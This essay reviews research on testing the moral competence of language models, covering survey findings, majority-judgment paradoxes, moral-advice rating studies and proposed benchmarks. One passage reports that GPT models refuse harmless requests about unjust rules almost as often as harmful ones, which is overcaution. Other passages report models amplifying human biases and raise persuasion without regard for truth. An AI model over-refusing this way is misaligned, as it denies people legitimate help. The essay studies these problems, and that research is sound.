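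The reasons a model gives for a moral verdict may not be the ones that produced it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 33 of them, researchers had models justify their verdicts, but none checked whether the verdicts were based on those justifications. Researchers could check this by changing only the fact a model cites. If it calls an operation wrong because the patient did not consent, its verdict should change when the patient does consent.

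### A perfect predictor of an unjust society

Suppose a town bars a religious minority from owning land, and 900 of its 1,000 adults find this acceptable. If a model predicts every adult's verdict correctly, its correlation with their answers is 1, its distance from the distribution of their answers is 0, and its normalised accuracy is at least 100%.

Someone now asks the model whether the law is just. Its predictions identify the 100 people who object, but they don't show that those people are right. If the model gives the common verdict, its accurate predictions lead it to endorse an injustice. If 90% of people in the next town object to the same law, the model gives the opposite verdict there, although the law does the same thing to the same kind of people. A judge who responded to reasons would look at what the law does to the minority and reach the same verdict in both towns.

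The example has historical parallels, since many societies that once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both. A moral relativist, who thinks that right and wrong depend on a society's own standards, could accept both of the model's verdicts. But relativism is contested in ethics, and a model's accuracy doesn't support it. Relativists also have trouble explaining how the opponents of slavery could have been right before their society agreed with them.

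A more modest defence treats common verdicts as evidence about what is right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is a good guide. If each of $n$ people (an odd number) independently has a probability $p$ of being right about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 101 people judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. If each is right 45% of the time, the chance is about 16%, and a larger group does even worse. The majority is therefore a good guide only if each person is right more than half the time and people do not all make the same mistake. A prejudice that everyone is taught breaks both conditions. Researchers also cannot measure how often people are right about moral questions without already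 knowing some of the answers.

Combining a population's judgments is also likely to produce an inconsistent set of views, even if each person is consistent, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. Suppose Sam did not help a friend move house, and three people agree that this was wrong if and only if Sam had promised to help and any such promise still held. The first person thinks both conditions were met. The second thinks Sam promised but was later released from the promise. The third thinks Sam never promised, but that a promise would still have held. A majority then accepts each condition, yet a majority also thinks Sam did nothing wrong.

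| | Sam promised | The promise still held | Sam acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that perfectly predicted the majority's answer to every question would answer that Sam made a promise, that the promise still held, and that breaking it was not wrong. These answers would match the vote, but together they are not a defensible view about Sam.

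Matching an expert's verdicts instead of the crowd's helps only to the extent that the expert is right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and chose the right response. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the choices and could predict the ethicist's advice in new cases. At best, it would approximate that ethicist's judgment. It needed a definite answer for every case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories.

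### Knowing a norm and judging by it

A model that correctly predicts a sound norm may still not follow it. Snoswell and colleagues argue that language models' moral understanding is far ahead of their moral behaviour. To find out whether a model follows a norm, researchers have to look at its own verdicts and conduct instead of its predictions.

In dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, a game about self-driving cars, many of OpenAI's models have stronger preferences than people. The figures below, from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, show how much each factor raises the probability that the respondent spares someone. A value of 0.4 means an increase of 40 percentage points.

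| Preference | People | Most models in the GPT-4o and o1 family |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
| People obeying the law over people breaking it | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Younger people over older people | 0.5 | 0.2 |

These differences are hard to interpret as a lack of competence. The human figures average over many players who disagree, so a single consistent person looks extreme by comparison, as in the kidney study. Someone who always spared people obeying the law would score close to 1, well above any of the models. It also isn't obvious that the average player is right to give a pedestrian hardly any priority over a passenger.

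Verdicts that depend on something plainly irrelevant are better evidence that a model fails to judge by reasons. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers to moral questions can change when the options are labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", a difference that is irrelevant under any moral theory. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up.

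Models can also pick up a human bias and amplify it. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o and other models judged people's competence from their faces, apparently with a stronger bias than human participants showed. The bias also appeared when the models rated faces on a nine-point scale and chose between candidates in simulated hiring. The prompts told the models to go with their instincts when unsure, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models show amplified cognitive biases on moral questions, a result that Wu and Dreher compare with their own.

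*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, so not every bias is a fault, and choosing which ones to remove from a model is an ethical decision. By the same argument, a model with fewer biases than people would not necessarily make better moral judgments.

Lazar's lab found another gap between what models know and what they do when rules don't deserve obedience. The researchers wrote harmless requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, along with requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok often helped with both. Claude and Gemini told the two apart better. Lazar blames the training that turns models into assistants, not a lack of ability. If he is right, the models can recognise a bad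 rule but have learned to enforce it anyway, which is a failure of practical competence.

### Being rated a good adviser

Many people think language models give good moral advice. In 2025 Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray compared advice from GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' dilemmas. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

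Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of the columns in that comparison may have been in GPT-4o's training data. For their own study at the Wharton School, they chose 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to reduce the effect of differences in style. The raters were 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy). None of them knew the source of each piece of advice.

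People who rated single pieces of advice found the two sources about equally useful. Those who chose between two replies to the same dilemma preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The figure was 59.6% for online participants, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for students, and only the online participants' preference was clearly different from chance. The experts' result comes from eleven people and is consistent with a true preference from about 34% to 75%.

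Researchers have also run moral Turing tests, which adapt Alan Turing's test of whether judges can tell a machine from a person. In one version, the judges decide whose moral reasoning is better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the highest-rated answer from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course.

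Participants who did not know a machine was involved rated GPT-4's passages higher than the human-written ones on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. After learning that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, they identified it more often than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's passages because they seemed better. They also worry about what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, persuasion without regard for the truth.

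High ratings from readers don't by themselves show that a model is wise, because they measure what readers think of its advice. In the town with the land law, an eloquent defence of the law would get excellent ratings. Appiah's own explanation, as reported in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, is that the model is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If so, high ratings partly reflect the model's ability to predict readers' verdicts, because a model that has learned what most readers already believe will give advice they agree with.

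Ratings also depend on more than the content of the advice. Lazar notes that response length and style often sway raters, and GPT-4's passages in the Turing test averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. Who people think wrote the advice matters too. In a second Wharton experiment, with 642 people, 72.6% said before seeing any advice that they would prefer it from a human expert. Among people who read both replies labeled by source, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who read them unlabeled. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, whether or not a human had.

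A reader who sees one reply also cannot tell whether the model would give the same advice to the next person. It might tell one person to confess an affair and tell another, who described the same situation in different words, to keep it secret, and both replies could get high ratings. The ratings are still useful evidence of moral performance on ordinary dilemmas, and they would have counted against GPT-4 if the experts had found its advice crude. But they provide very little evidence about why the model gives the advice it does.

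### What a test of competence would need

According to UAB Reporter, Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including May, argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) that existing tests cannot show whether a model has moral competence.

Models were trained on the standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them, so a test needs new cases, written to catch a model that only predicts the answer people want. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination that makes a father his own child's half-brother, which a model relying on surface resemblance might treat as incest. Models have also given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a short reply, so researchers need to repeat each case in several wordings and formats.

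A competent judge also has to know which details matter. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues propose test questions in which researchers can swap many details, some morally relevant and some not. A tester could then take the rate at which a model's verdict changes when it should and subtract the rate at which it changes when it shouldn't. A model that changed its verdict at every new detail would score 0, as would one that never changed it. Delphi did well on relevant changes, such as adding that a bear was killed to save a child, but it also gave different verdicts on practising drums at 12:15 and at 12:30.

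Anyone testing moral competence has to decide which details are relevant, and this is itself a moral judgment. Nobody thinks the day of the week matters, but people disagree about whether a patient's drinking should count against their claim to a kidney. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism and suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may take a global effort.

Snoswell and colleagues would judge models by whether their verdicts are reasonable rather than by whether they match a single answer. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference such as crowdworkers' judgments, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable. They propose that a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, judges similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. They also object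 that nearly all tests use short cases in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model. They would prefer to give models raw records, such as logs of an AI agent's work, and test whether they notice that something morally important is happening. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information.

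MINT Research Lab, which Lazar leads, has tried to test whether models notice what matters in a case, connect it to reasons, turn those reasons into a verdict, and judge consistently across cases. In its first experiment, reported in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), people and models analysed 12 cases in steps. Judges who did not know whether a person or a model had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as people's, but the models did worse relative to people when the cases contained a lot of irrelevant detail.

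A later experiment with 1,000 cases found that newer models picked out much the same features with and without distracting material. Lazar takes this as a sign that models have nearly solved the problem of noticing what matters in written cases. However, the experiment tested only whether each model's answers changed when distracting material was added, so a model that consistently overlooked something important would also pass.

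The lab also re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each case. The best models had met only 60% to 70% of the criteria. When Lazar's team instead asked models to write the criteria, the models' versions scored as high as 89% against the philosophers'. Comparing criteria is a better test than matching verdicts, because the philosophers' criteria list reasons. But it still measures agreement with people, and models were trained on a great deal of moral philosophy.

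Models did worse at judging coherently across cases. The lab built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more worth choosing than the one before. For example, a ladder might list increasingly large donations to famine relief. If a model prefers a $1,000 donation to some fixed alternative 80% of the time, it should prefer a $10,000 donation to that alternative at least as often. The best models scored 70% to 80% on this kind of check, and a base model scored 10%. The lab ran each comparison only 20 times, so a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, and chance could explain some of the failures.

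Lazar concludes that today's models are comprehensively competent at analyzing single cases, that they probably reason better about morality than the median human, and that no fundamental obstacle keeps them from acquiring the rest of moral competence. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. They disagree partly about what the evidence has to show. Lazar gives a lot of weight to the quality of a model's analysis, while May wants evidence that the relevant reasons produce the answer, so a model could do very well on Lazar's tests of single cases without settling May's question.

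### What a predictor is good for without competence

A model that accurately predicts people's moral verdicts is a useful source of facts about people, even if it has no moral competence. Such facts often bear on what someone ought to do. Before joking at a funeral or giving an official a present, for example, it helps to know whether others will be hurt or suspect a bribe. Someone who uses a model this way treats its prediction as one premise in their own moral judgment.

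For some questions, accurately predicting people's verdicts nearly gives the answer. Aharoni and colleagues distinguish moral transgressions, which typically involve harm and which people condemn whatever the authorities say, from breaches of convention, which usually harm nobody directly. If laughing in a job interview is rude only because people there consider it rude, an accurate prediction of their reaction tells us almost everything about whether it is rude. Much of what models predicted so well in the study of everyday norms is of this kind. But predicting people's verdicts could not settle whether the land law is just. Many acts fall between the two, such as jumping a queue, which breaks a convention but is also unfair to the people waiting.

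The prediction also has to be accurate about what matters to the decision. A real Dr Bauer, deciding whether to report the fraud, would want to know how colleagues were likely to react. People in the study rated a whistleblower as more hostile than someone who stayed silent, while DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss rated the whistleblower as slightly less hostile. A doctor who relied on those three models would be unprepared for colleagues' suspicion.
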